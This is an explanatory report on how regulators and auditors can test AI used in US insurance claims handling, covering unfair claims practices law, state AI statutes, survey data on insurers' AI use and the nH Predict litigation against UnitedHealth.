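# Auditing AI in insurance claims handling with market conduct examination methods

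## How insurance claims are decided, examined and automated

An insurance claim is a request that an insurer pay for a loss under a policy. In the United States, state regulators check how insurers handle claims through market conduct examinations, which inspect how an insurer treats its customers rather than whether it is solvent. Examiners draw a sample of claims, check how each was handled against the state's unfair claims practices law (the statutes and regulations that forbid certain treatment of claimants) and report how often the insurer broke the rules. Regulators developed this method for decisions made by people. Insurers now use artificial intelligence at many of the same steps, and much of the method still applies, because a claim handled by software still has a correct outcome under the policy, a deadline and a record of how it was handled.

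### One claim from notice to payment

When a homeowner reports water damage from a burst kitchen supply line, the insurer opens a claim file, which holds the evidence, notes, letters, decisions, payments and their dates. An adjuster, who investigates claims for the insurer, first confirms eligibility by checking that the policy was in force on the day of the loss and covers that house. The adjuster then determines the cause of loss. Photographs and the plumber's invoice may point to a sudden break or to a joint that had dripped for months. A typical homeowners policy covers the sudden break and excludes the slow leak, so how the adjuster applies the coverage and its exclusions depends on that finding.

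The payment is calculated with simple arithmetic, but the inputs can be disputed. Suppose the repair estimate is $12,000, the adjuster takes off 25% for the age of the floor, and the policy has a $1,000 deductible, the part of the loss that the homeowner bears. The insurer pays $8,000. Many policies release the withheld $3,000 once she has made the repairs. If the adjuster had wrongly estimated the repairs at $10,000, the insurer would have paid $6,500, and she might never have known about the error.

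The insurer then tells the policyholder by letter whether it will pay the claim in full, pay part of it or deny it. A denial should cite the policy language it is based on. A policyholder who disagrees can ask the insurer to reconsider, complain to the state insurance department or sue. Many property policies also let either side demand an appraisal, in which each side names an appraiser and an umpire resolves anything the two appraisers can't agree on. Appraisal generally settles how much the damage costs, not whether the policy covers it.

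Health claims are handled differently, mainly because the most important decision often comes before there is a bill. For many treatments the insurer requires prior authorization, which means it decides before treatment whether it will pay. That decision usually depends on medical necessity, meaning whether the treatment suits the patient's condition by accepted clinical standards and the plan's own criteria. The evidence is a medical chart, and a doctor's office usually argues for payment. After treatment the provider submits a coded bill, which the insurer checks against the authorization and the plan's benefits. Patients in most private plans can appeal first to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer.

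Patients and their doctors appeal few denials. *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (Carroll, 2025), an American Medical Association slide deck for state legislators, cites research by the health policy organization KFF on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed a little under one denial in ten. We can't infer from the success rate how many of the other 88% of denials were wrong, since people presumably appeal their stronger cases. But the high success rate does mean that an insurer cannot cite a low number of appeals as evidence that its denials were right. In a survey that Carroll also cites, only 20% of physicians said they always appeal. Their reasons for not appealing were the expected outcome, a lack of resources and the urgency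 of care.

### Who oversees claims

State insurance departments are the main regulators of homeowners and auto claims, and of health policies that insurers sell to individuals and employers. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of chief regulators from the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The NAIC writes model laws and shared examination guidance. It cannot fine insurers, and its model laws take effect only in states that adopt them.

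Two large groups of health claims fall mostly outside this system. For Medicare Advantage, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services sets the rules on coverage decisions and appeals, and federal law displaces state rules except those on licensing and solvency. Employer health plans come under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which the US Department of Labor enforces. If the employer buys a policy, the state still regulates the insurer that sold it. If the employer pays the claims itself, as many large employers do, ERISA prevents the state from treating the plan as an insurer, even when the employer hires an insurance company to process the claims.

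Two people can have insurance cards from the same company, and the same software can assess identical requests from them, yet a state examiner can pull only one of their files. A clean examination of a large health insurer therefore covers only some of its decisions, possibly fewer than half.

### What an examination involves

Examiners work from the NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook*, which covers scheduling, data requests, sampling and report writing. An examination is usually prompted by a rise in complaints, odd figures in insurers' annual data filings or a similar signal, though some follow a routine schedule. The insurance department notifies the company and requests data on all its claims in a given period. Examiners confirm that the data are complete, draw a sample and check the files against a set of standards. If a file appears to break a rule, the examiner writes a short document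 called a criticism, which states the facts and cites the law. The company responds by agreeing, disputing the finding or producing a missing record. Examiners count the remaining violations, compare the error rate with a benchmark (7% for claims) and draft a report, which the company can comment on. The department may then order corrections, payments to claimants or a fine.

State fines over claims handling have been small. *Top 10 Reasons P/C Insurers Run Afoul of Regulators' Market Conduct Exams* (Sams 2020) reports a count by Kathy Donovan of the compliance firm Wolters Kluwer. In 2019, states took 270 enforcement actions against property and casualty insurers over claims and fined them $4.675 million, or about $17,000 an action. Examiners most often criticized missed deadlines, followed by incorrect payments and defective denial notices. Automation should make deadlines easier to meet,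 so an insurer could improve on the fault examiners cite most while making more payment errors.

### What claims software does

For the burst pipe claim, one program might extract the date and price from the plumber's invoice, and another might estimate the repair cost from photographs. In health insurance, the counterpart to the repair estimate is a model that estimates how long a patient will need care. A fraud model scores the claim, then refers it to an investigator or clears it for quick payment. A language model summarizes the file or drafts the letter. A recommending system proposes an outcome to the adjuster, while a deciding system pays or denies the claim without an adjuster. An agent carries out several of these steps in sequence, looking up records and operating other software.

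Regulators also sort AI by technique. Minutes of an August meeting (NAIC, 2026) record three working definitions. Predictive AI scores, ranks or flags, as in claims triage. Generative AI creates content such as summaries and letters, and its output can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI works through a series of steps toward a goal. Materials for a later meeting that month (NAIC, 2026) describe the particular danger that an agent's error can trigger others and spread through a workflow before a person can intervene. In the pipe claim, a misread date on the invoice could make a sudden break look like a months-old leak. An agent with enough authority would then apply the exclusion and send the denial before anyone had looked at the invoice.

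The software's role in handling a claim matters more to an audit than the technique it uses, because one insurer can use a predictive model to inform adjusters and another can use the same model to replace them.

One published example of a system that recommends decisions comes from product warranties, a simpler relative of insurance. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open language model with 8 billion parameters, trained further on a company's past warranty claims, which were drawn from a history of millions. The model receives the customer's complaint and the cause of the fault and generates the corrective action, which an adjuster can use to approve the claim faster. In about 80% of the evaluated cases, its output was nearly identical to the action on record, a much better result than general-purpose commercial models achieved. The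 design is cautious, since the model runs on the company's own machines, has one narrow task and does not decide payments. But the evaluation compared its output with the company's past actions. If staff had habitually approved a cheaper repair than the warranty promised, a model that copied them would have scored well. An insurance auditor instead needs an answer that qualified reviewers reach from the policy and the file, which is more expensive to obtain.

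### Advisory and deciding systems

An advisory system gives its output to a person, who is supposed to weigh it before anything happens to the claim, while a deciding system's output takes effect without that step. An auditor can judge a deciding system by its outcomes. An advisory system takes more work to audit because its effect depends on what people do with the advice, and some may sign off without examining the claim.

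The NAIC has been developing a tool that examiners can use to gather information about an insurer's AI. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, suggested leaving out algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. Regulators refused at a December 2025 meeting, saying that such algorithms still influence the people who decide (NAIC, 2026). The *Testimony of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2025) to New York legislators likewise states that decisions "made or supported by AI" must comply with insurance law, so an insurer is not exempt because a person makes the final decision.

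The best evidence on how common deciding systems are covers health insurers. The NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, published in May 2025, reports that 54 of 84 companies estimated that none of their algorithms ran without human intervention. This is weak evidence that such systems are rare, for two reasons. Fourteen of the 84 companies put all their algorithms under "other", in some cases because they did not use AI for decisions, and these companies are necessarily among the 54. The question was also about algorithms rather than decisions, so a program that approved half of all requests counted the same as one that staff rarely opened.

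Of 76 companies selling individual major medical policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 had it in production. Nine were using, planning or exploring AI for denials, and four had it in production. These counts are rough, because a general table in the same survey shows only 18 companies with any prior authorization AI in production. One insurer explained that its model either approves a request or passes it to a human reviewer, and never denies one. That is a sensible safeguard, but the model still decides every request it approves, and reviewers may well know that the requests they receive are the ones the model did not approve.

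### How many insurers use AI for claims

The NAIC has surveyed insurers one line of business at a time, and *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compared the results. The percentages below cover companies that were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it.

| Line of insurance | Survey year | Companies | Any AI | AI in claims | AI in fraud detection |
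|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auto | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| Homeowners | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Health | 2024–25 | 93 | 92% | 54% | 65% |

The 92% for health comes from a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. Cole and colleagues give 84%, the figure from the NAIC's press release (2025), but it counts only current use, so it isn't comparable with the figures for the other lines.

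Actual use in claims was lower than the table suggests. Nearly half of auto insurers already used AI as an information source for adjusters, more than for any other claims purpose. Among homeowners insurers, the leading claims use was subrogation, the recovery of money from whoever caused the loss, at nearly 23%. In health, 31 companies, a third of those surveyed, had AI in production for claims adjudication. The memo by Humphreys gives 62% for the same item. That figure matches 31 of the 50 companies that had or planned such a use, but readers could easily mistake it for a share of all insurers. The health survey excluded insurers' work administering self-funded employer plans.

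The bigger problem is that the auto report, dated December 2022 on the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* topic page, and the homeowners report, dated August 2023, largely predate insurers' use of generative AI. Newer evidence is thinner. *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reports Moody's finding that two-thirds of insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations, but gives no separate figure for claims. The head of ACORD, the insurance industry's data standards body, said in *Insurance AI's Next Test* (Blosfield, 2026) that insurers were beginning to look toward agentic AI. Lemonade, an insurer that markets itself on automation, goes further than most. According to Quartr's undated *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary*, the company automates over 50% of its claims and pays more than 50% instantly. The summary was aimed at investors, and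 it does not define "automated" or give a figure for automated denials.

These figures depend on what counts as AI. The health survey included generalized linear models, a long-established statistical technique, while the auto and homeowners surveys excluded them, which alone raises the health figures. Other exclusions lower them. The NAIC told health insurers to leave out scorecards that use fixed rules to turn a person's characteristics into a decision, and it distinguished AI from standard algorithms that follow predetermined steps. An insurer could therefore truthfully report using no AI even if its software denied thousands of claims a day by rejecting every claim whose diagnosis and procedure codes didn't match.

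## Turning unfair claims practices law into pass or fail tests

Examiners fail a claim file when it breaks a written rule, and most rules on claims come from the NAIC's Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act, usually called Model Act 900. The NAIC first put the forbidden practices into a broader model law on unfair trade in 1972 and made them a separate act in 1990. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Unfair Claim Settlement Practices Act* (2025), most states have adopted at least portions of it. The act covers health, property and auto claims but excludes workers' compensation and three specialized commercial lines. Its definition of "insurer" includes adjusters and third-party administrators, the firms that process claims for insurers, so an administrator that decides claims with its own software is directly subject to the act. A vendor that only licenses a model to an insurer probably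 isn't, so the insurer is responsible for the model's errors.

### What the Model Act forbids

The act lists 14 unfair practices. An insurer may not knowingly misrepresent facts or policy terms that bear on coverage. A chatbot that told the homeowner with the burst pipe that her policy excluded all water damage would have misstated the policy, but the insurer could argue that it did not knowingly misrepresent the terms and so did not break the law. Insurers must also acknowledge communications about a claim with reasonable promptness and supply claim forms within 15 days of a request.

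Several duties concern the claim decision. The insurer must investigate reasonably before it refuses to pay, and must affirm or deny coverage within a reasonable time after finishing its investigation. Once liability is reasonably clear, it must try in good faith to settle promptly and fairly. It may not push people into lawsuits by offering substantially less than they later recover. If it denies a claim or offers a compromise, it must promptly give the claimant a reasonable and accurate explanation. The remaining duties are narrower, such as those on duplicate paperwork and the quality of work at repair shops that the insurer requires customers to use.

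One practice on the list is failing to adopt and implement reasonable standards for prompt investigation and settlement, which is a fault in the insurer's procedures rather than in a single claim. For a human claims department, those standards are in manuals and training materials. When software handles the claim, they are also in the model's instructions, its thresholds and the rules for sending claims to a person. An auditor who reads only the manual could miss the standards the insurer actually applies.

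Violations examiners have already cited show how such a rule could go wrong in software. Claims Journal's *Improper Documentation a Frequent Reason for Claims Handling Citations* (2020) describes a Connecticut insurer that set "unreasonable and arbitrary limits" on what it paid for paint and materials in vehicle repairs, and a California insurer that improperly applied depreciation to a contractor's overhead and profit. A few lines of code would build either practice into an estimating program, which would then apply it to every estimate.

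### Deadlines, with California as the example

The Model Act uses the word "reasonable" throughout, but a test needs a more precise standard. State regulations often provide one by setting a time limit in days. Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog's *California Claims Handling Requirements* lists California's main limits, all in calendar days. The limits start from different events, as the dates below show for a single property claim.

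| Insurer's duty | Limit | Clock starts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the claim, send forms, begin investigating | 15 days | Notice of the claim | Notice March 1, due March 16 |
| Accept or deny | 40 days | Receipt of proof of claim | Proof March 20, due April 29 |
| Pay the undisputed amount | 30 days | Acceptance | Accepted April 20, due May 20 |

The insurer must also update the claimant every 30 days while the claim stays open. The California Insurance Code (2024) requires the insurer to send the policyholder a copy of the state's list of unfair practices within 15 days of receiving notice of a claim. The California Code of Regulations' *Duties upon Receipt of Communications* (2024) allows insurers 21 days to answer the insurance department's questions about a claim.

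The 40 days are an outer limit. The regulation, as quoted in Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog's *Know the Regs to Use the Regs*, requires the insurer to decide "immediately, but in no event more than" 40 days after proof of claim. The word "immediately" matters more for software than it did for people, because a program may be able to approve a claim in seconds. If the insurer configured such a program to hold large claims until day 39, every file would pass a day count, but the insurer would have trouble arguing that it had decided immediately. An auditor can look for this by comparing waiting times for large and small claims.

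Other states set different limits. Some require only reasonable promptness, according to PropertyCasualty360's *State Claim Handling Requirements* (2022). In those states, the auditor can test against the insurer's own written standard, since the 2017 edition of the NAIC's handbook directs examiners to check whether the company followed its own standards as well as the state's. A lax standard is easy to pass, so the auditor should also say whether the standard is reasonable.

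### One violation per act, or only a general business practice

An auditor needs to know what the state counts as a violation before counting failures. The Model Act prohibits a listed practice only if the insurer commits it flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the Act, or so often that it indicates a general business practice. Claims Journal (2011) reported that only a few states had adopted the "flagrantly and in conscious disregard" wording, so frequency is the usual test. California punishes either a general business practice or a single act that the insurer commits knowingly.

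The choice between these designs matters a great deal when one model repeats the same error. Suppose an insurer closes 100,000 homeowners claims a year. Its document reader misreads a common format of plumber's invoice, so the insurer wrongly denies 2,000 pipe claims. The error rate across all claims is 2%, well below the 7% benchmark, so an examiner who sampled from all claims would have no presumption of a general business practice. But nearly every decision on claims with that invoice format is wrong. In California, each denial could count separately if the insurer acted knowingly.

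The insurer and the regulator would disagree about whether that is a general business practice, because they would use different denominators. The insurer would call it one mistake in one program and point out that 98% of its claims were unaffected. A regulator could answer that software which applies the same faulty instruction to every matching claim is more uniform than any habit of the insurer's staff. The regulator has the stronger argument, because the statute is about how the insurer treats claimants, and a claimant with that invoice was almost certain to lose. But the statute uses the word "frequency", and a court might well side with the insurer. An auditor should therefore report the error rates for all claims and for the affected group, with the number of people in each.

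The two designs can also lead to very different penalties. The Model Act caps penalties at $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total, or $25,000 and $250,000 for flagrant violations. Under the $100,000 cap, the insurer would pay at most $50 for each of the 2,000 wrongly denied homeowners. California allows up to $5,000 per act, or $10,000 if the act is willful, and no total cap applied in the PacifiCare case, the largest test of per-act counting.

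California found that cost cutting after UnitedHealthcare bought the health insurer PacifiCare in 2005 had badly damaged PacifiCare's claims handling. In 2014 the state's insurance commissioner counted 908,547 violations and imposed $173.6 million in penalties (California Department of Insurance, *Court upholds Fair Claims Settlement Practices Regulations…*, 2018). That is about $191 per violation. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalties would have totaled $4.5 billion, while the Model Act's higher cap would have limited them to $250,000.

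PacifiCare argued that the state could not fine it, even for intentional acts, unless it knew that it committed them often enough to amount to a general business practice. A trial court agreed, but a state appeals court rejected the argument in 2018 and upheld the regulations behind $91 million of the penalties. The trial court had thrown out the rest of the penalties on other grounds, and both sides appealed. The case was still unresolved in July 2022, when the Civil Justice Association of California's *PacifiCare v. Lara* (2022) argued to the state's Supreme Court that it was important. The $173.6 million the commissioner imposed is therefore a poor guide to what an insurer would end up paying.

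The most useful part of the 2018 ruling for AI is its test for knowledge. The court held that it is enough if employees or agents were aware of facts from which a reasonable person would have known the company was breaking the law, so the state need not prove that anyone there actually knew. The court also accepted that many people handle a claim and that their combined acts can add up to an unfair practice. Perhaps nobody at an insurer knows that a model misreads invoices on the day it goes live, but once an adjuster has reported the problem, or several appeals have succeeded on the same point, the insurer will find it much harder to plead ignorance. An auditor should therefore record the dates of both the first warning and the fault. If an adjuster reported the misreading in March and engineers fixed it in June, the denials in between are the easiest to count as knowing.

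Regulators don't always charge the full penalty for every violation. In 2022 the California Department of Managed Health Care, the state's other health insurance regulator, fined Anthem Blue Cross $360,000 for failing to mail 363,257 benefit statements, or about a dollar each. It also fined the company $750,000 for misapplying office visit costs to the deductibles of 6,561 people, or about $114 a person. Anthem had reported both problems itself and reimbursed enrollees $9.2 million, according to the department's *DMHC Fines Anthem Blue Cross $1.1 Million* (2022). The repayment was more than eight times the fines, so an insurer that repeats a fault at scale may pay more to correct it than it pays in fines.

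### Three duties as tests

To turn a duty into a test, the auditor writes down what evidence to look at and what result counts as a pass. This has to happen before anyone opens the sample, or reviewers will judge hard files inconsistently. The table lists the evidence and passing result for three duties, using California's deadline for the first.

| Duty | Evidence | Pass condition | Is the claim file enough? |
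|---|---|---|---|
| Decide in time | Proof of claim, status letters, decision letter, and the date of each | Written decision, or written reasons for needing longer, within 40 days of adequate proof | Usually, after a check of its dates against upload and mailing logs |
| Explain a denial | Letter, policy in force at the loss, recorded reason for the decision | Letter cites the policy term, gives the facts that trigger it, includes required notices and matches the recorded reason | For the letter's contents, yes; for the real reason, no |
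| Investigate before refusing | Documents received, steps taken, inputs that the software read | Insurer obtained the evidence it needed on the disputed fact and took all of it into account | No |

The hard part of a timeliness test is deciding which date to count from. Suppose the homeowner uploads her plumber's invoice on March 20, but the document reader fails to recognize it and the system asks for it again. She resends it on April 5, and the insurer denies the claim on May 10. The insurer passes if the examiner counts 35 days from April 5, but fails if the count is 51 days from March 20. The NAIC's handbook lets examiners exclude delays beyond the insurer's control, such as those caused by an uncooperative policyholder, but a failure of the insurer's own software doesn't qualify. The file therefore fails if the invoice was adequate proof on March 20. However, the first upload may never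 have reached the claim file, and the examiner would then find it only in the upload log.

An explanation can fail even when the decision is right. Claims Journal describes an Illinois insurer that denied a claim and gave proper notice on time but omitted the policyholder's right to contact the state insurance department. That file fails, though nothing suggests that the insurer owed any money. A generated letter can be harder to judge. It might cite the exclusion for slow leaks, which fits the photographs, while the system's record shows that it denied the claim because a fraud score crossed a threshold. That letter should fail because the act requires an accurate explanation of the basis for the denial, and the exclusion was not the basis. An auditor who read only the claim file would pass it, so the auditor also needs the system's record of the decision.

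Of the three duties, the duty to investigate depends most on the system's records, because a file can contain all the right evidence even if no one considered it. Suppose a plumber's invoice has two pages, and the second says that the supply line broke suddenly. The software extracts text only from the first page and recommends denial for a slow leak, and an adjuster approves the recommendation within a minute. The investigation looks reasonable on paper because the insurer gathered photographs and an invoice, and a person signed off. But an input log would show that the software never processed the second page, and an access log might show that the adjuster never opened the invoice. The file fails this test, but it would pass if the adjuster had read both pages and still concluded that the leak was slow. That decision might still be wrong and would need to be tested separately.

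People can still disagree about how much investigation is "reasonable" for a given claim, though few would send an engineer to inspect a $300 loss. An auditor can reduce this disagreement by listing in advance, for each common type of claim, the facts that decide coverage and the evidence that normally establishes them. A denial that rests on a disputed fact would then fail if the insurer did not obtain that evidence, unless the claim file explains why.

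One file can fail several tests. The two-page invoice led to a poor investigation, an inaccurate letter and no payment on a valid claim. Under the NAIC's handbook, a file can fail only once when examiners measure compliance with a standard that contains several tests, but it can fail every test when they measure each one separately. Where one failure guarantees another, examiners following the handbook should explain the connection. Tracing each failure to its cause also helps in an AI audit, because a reader may otherwise mistake one extraction error for three unrelated problems.

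### Rules written for AI

The duties above apply whether a person or a program handled the claim. Since 2023, though, regulators and legislators have added rules aimed at AI. The broadest is the NAIC's Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI systems, adopted in December 2023. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to an NAIC list (2026). Another four states (California, Colorado, New York and Texas) had their own regulations or guidance. The other 22 states, including Florida, had neither.

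*Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) is the Connecticut Insurance Department's version of the bulletin. The department expects every insurer to keep a written program for AI that makes or supports regulated decisions, with controls in proportion to the possible harm and methods for finding errors and bias. The program should cover vendors' systems, notice to consumers and testing after launch. The department can ask for the records in a market conduct examination, and insurers based in Connecticut must file a certification every year.

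A bulletin explains how a regulator interprets existing law, so an auditor can base fewer definite failures on it than on a statute. An auditor can check whether the written program exists and whether the insurer ran the tests described in it, but a company could pass both checks and still deny valid claims. The Connecticut bulletin defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms the consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. A correct denial is therefore not an adverse outcome, and an auditor can count adverse outcomes only after determining the correct decisions. The bulletin lists comparison with expert review as one method of validation.

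Statutes on automated denials are firmer, but most apply only to health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers software that health insurers use to review medical necessity. The software must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The state can inspect the software. Other states word their laws differently.

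| State law | In force | Rule on denials for medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; a qualified professional decides |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Automated system may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; insurers report whether they used AI in adverse decisions |
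| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | Medical director reviews each denial and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation |

Testing one file against all of these laws shows how they differ. Suppose a model recommends ending a patient's stay in a nursing facility, and a physician reads the chart for ten minutes, agrees and signs the denial. The denial should pass in Nebraska, because the AI was not the sole basis, and in Arizona, because the physician used independent judgment. It probably passes in California and Maryland if the model drew on the patient's own record. The insurer is more exposed in Texas, where a recommendation that shaped the denial could mean that the system "partly" made it. If the physician had instead signed after five seconds, the claim file might look the same, but the denial should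 fail in Arizona and could fail in the other states. To apply these laws, an auditor needs a record of what the reviewer opened and for how long, and even that won't prove independent judgment.

Medicare Advantage plans are subject to federal rules instead. Since 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services has required them to decide medical necessity based on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. Under the agency's February 2024 guidance, a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. The agency later proposed separate guardrails for AI but left them out of its April 2025 final rule. The general requirements still apply, and they can support much the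 same tests as California's law.

Homeowners and auto claims have fewer rules of this kind. Colorado will add some on January 1, 2027, when SB26-189 takes effect. *AI Governance Expectations on the Rise for Insurers Amid New Regulatory Activity* (Oliveri, Mulrow-Peattie and Eisenberg, 2026) explains that the law replaces the state's earlier, broader AI act and expressly covers consequential insurance decisions. Companies must give notice when they use automated technology in such a decision. After an adverse result, they must let people see and correct their data and request meaningful human review. They must also keep compliance records for at least three years. An auditor could turn each of these requirements into a test, but should not apply the tests to files from before the law takes effect.

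The same caution applies to Connecticut's newest proposal. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on December 4 that insurers would have to keep testing their AI and be able to halt unauthorized AI actions. Testing after launch is now an expectation in a bulletin, and adopting the proposal would move it toward a requirement. The ability to halt a system matters most for AI agents. For now, the proposal is a useful sign of what examiners may ask for next. Twelve states, including Connecticut, have also been piloting the NAIC's questionnaire on insurers' AI.

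Connecticut has also used its position as a buyer. In September 2026 it announced rules on AI in the health plans it runs for state employees and members of its Partnership Plan. These plans cover more than 270,000 people in all, according to *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans* (Udoma, 2026).

### The dispute over federal preemption

Some of these state laws face a federal challenge. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national policy on AI. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding and asked officials to draft legislation to override state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so insurers must follow the state laws until a court blocks them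 or Congress overrides them. Six months after the order, Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, found that Congress had stalled and that states were increasingly regulating AI.

The administration argues that a patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce and holds back American companies. For insurance, the states have an unusually strong reply in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Under the act, a federal statute doesn't override a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. The act also shields state insurance regulation from most arguments based on the Commerce Clause alone. Congress could still override the states with a new law that specifically relates to insurance.

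That protection is uneven. SB 815 is plainly an insurance law because Texas wrote it into its insurance code. Colorado's SB26-189 covers many industries, so a court might decide that Colorado did not enact it to regulate insurance. Connecticut's rules for its employee plans may be safer for a different reason: the executive order exempted states' own purchasing and use of AI from the legislation it called for.

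Ordinary unfair claims practices law is the least exposed to legal challenges against AI regulation. A rule that an insurer must decide within 40 days, or investigate before it refuses to pay, doesn't mention AI. An auditor can test each file against those duties first and record breaches of AI laws separately, so that the findings under ordinary law remain if a court later strikes down an AI statute.

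### Claims duties in the UK and the EU

British and European rules rely more on broad duties than on day counts. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, not to reject them unreasonably, and to pay promptly once the parties have agreed terms. A 2016 law also added a term to insurance contracts that the insurer must pay within a reasonable time. The EU has no single code for claims handling, though its motor insurance directive gives insurers three months to make a reasoned offer or reply to an injured person's claim. The insurance entry in the EU AI Act's high-risk list covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so it excludes models that only decide claims, as well as all homeowners and auto insurance. Under data protection law in both the UK and the EU, however, a person who receives a significant decision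 made solely by automated means can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result.

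## What documented cases of algorithmic claims handling show

After turning the law into tests, an auditor still has to decide where to look for failures. Lawsuits and official investigations are the best guide, although courts have not yet decided most of the allegations in them. Some of the alleged faults came from how a model makes its estimates, others from settings that an insurer or vendor chose, and others from how managers treated the staff who used the output. Each kind of fault leaves evidence in different records.

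### nH Predict at UnitedHealth

The most closely watched case concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, manages post-acute care (mainly stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities) for Medicare Advantage insurers. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in May 2020. The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients in a database. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, puts the database at about six million patients.

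The main output of nH Predict is an estimated length of stay in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists others, including the patient's likely physical gains, the risk of a return to the hospital and the help the patient will need at home. The company describes nH Predict as a planning tool that lets staff arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient is discharged.

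The two sides disagree about who decides when coverage ends. UnitedHealth says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay is still medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physician medical directors. According to the company, these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

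Even on that account, the software affects patients, because coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still necessary. A patient with a 17-day prediction may therefore face a review earlier than a similar patient with a 25-day prediction. If some reviews wrongly end coverage, the first patient faces that risk sooner, even if the physician never sees the prediction. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule. An auditor could check how much judgment they use by comparing the predicted discharge dates with the dates of reviews and denials.

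The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, go further and allege that the prediction replaced the physician's decision. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he had physical therapy in early July 2022, that someone appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies the central allegations. The admissions do not establish why his coverage ended, which is the point in dispute.

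The most damaging evidence so far concerns how naviHealth managed its staff. The health news outlet STAT obtained internal documents showing a 2023 target to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Potter writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a patient with a 16.6-day prediction, 1% is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to averages over many patients. It would still have pushed staff to keep individual stays close to the prediction.

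An accurate model would not fix that problem. If the predicted stay is the median for similar patients, half of them need longer, and a coordinator who holds everyone to the prediction will cut off people who still need care. An auditor who tested only the model's average accuracy would miss this fault, because it comes from using the prediction as a target.

There is some evidence of denials that closely matched predictions. In a document that Senate investigators obtained, naviHealth projected that a patient admitted in June 2019, before UnitedHealth bought the company, would need 16.6 days of care. The patient's attorney said that naviHealth denied coverage on the 17th day. One match could be a coincidence, but a cluster of denials just after the predicted dates across thousands of patients would be hard to explain that way.

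The case has moved slowly, and mostly on questions of law. In February 2025 the judge held that federal Medicare law displaced most of the claims but not those for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so a court can consider whether the company kept that promise, which is a narrower question than whether the denials were right.

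A March 2026 ruling on evidence is more useful to an auditor, because it works as a list of records to request. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge required UnitedHealth to produce documents on:

- what nH Predict was for, what benefits the company expected and whether it was meant to supplant physicians' decisions
- projected savings on post-acute care from the purchase of naviHealth
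- performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care
- oversight of the software by the company's internal AI Review Board
- government investigations of its use of AI on post-acute claims

The order covers claims policies and training from January 2017 onward, well before UnitedHealth says it began using the software in July 2019, so that the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after the change. The judge let the company withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind nH Predict because they had little bearing on whether it broke a promise about who decides claims. A state or federal examiner would be asking whether the decisions were right, so they should want at least the guidelines.

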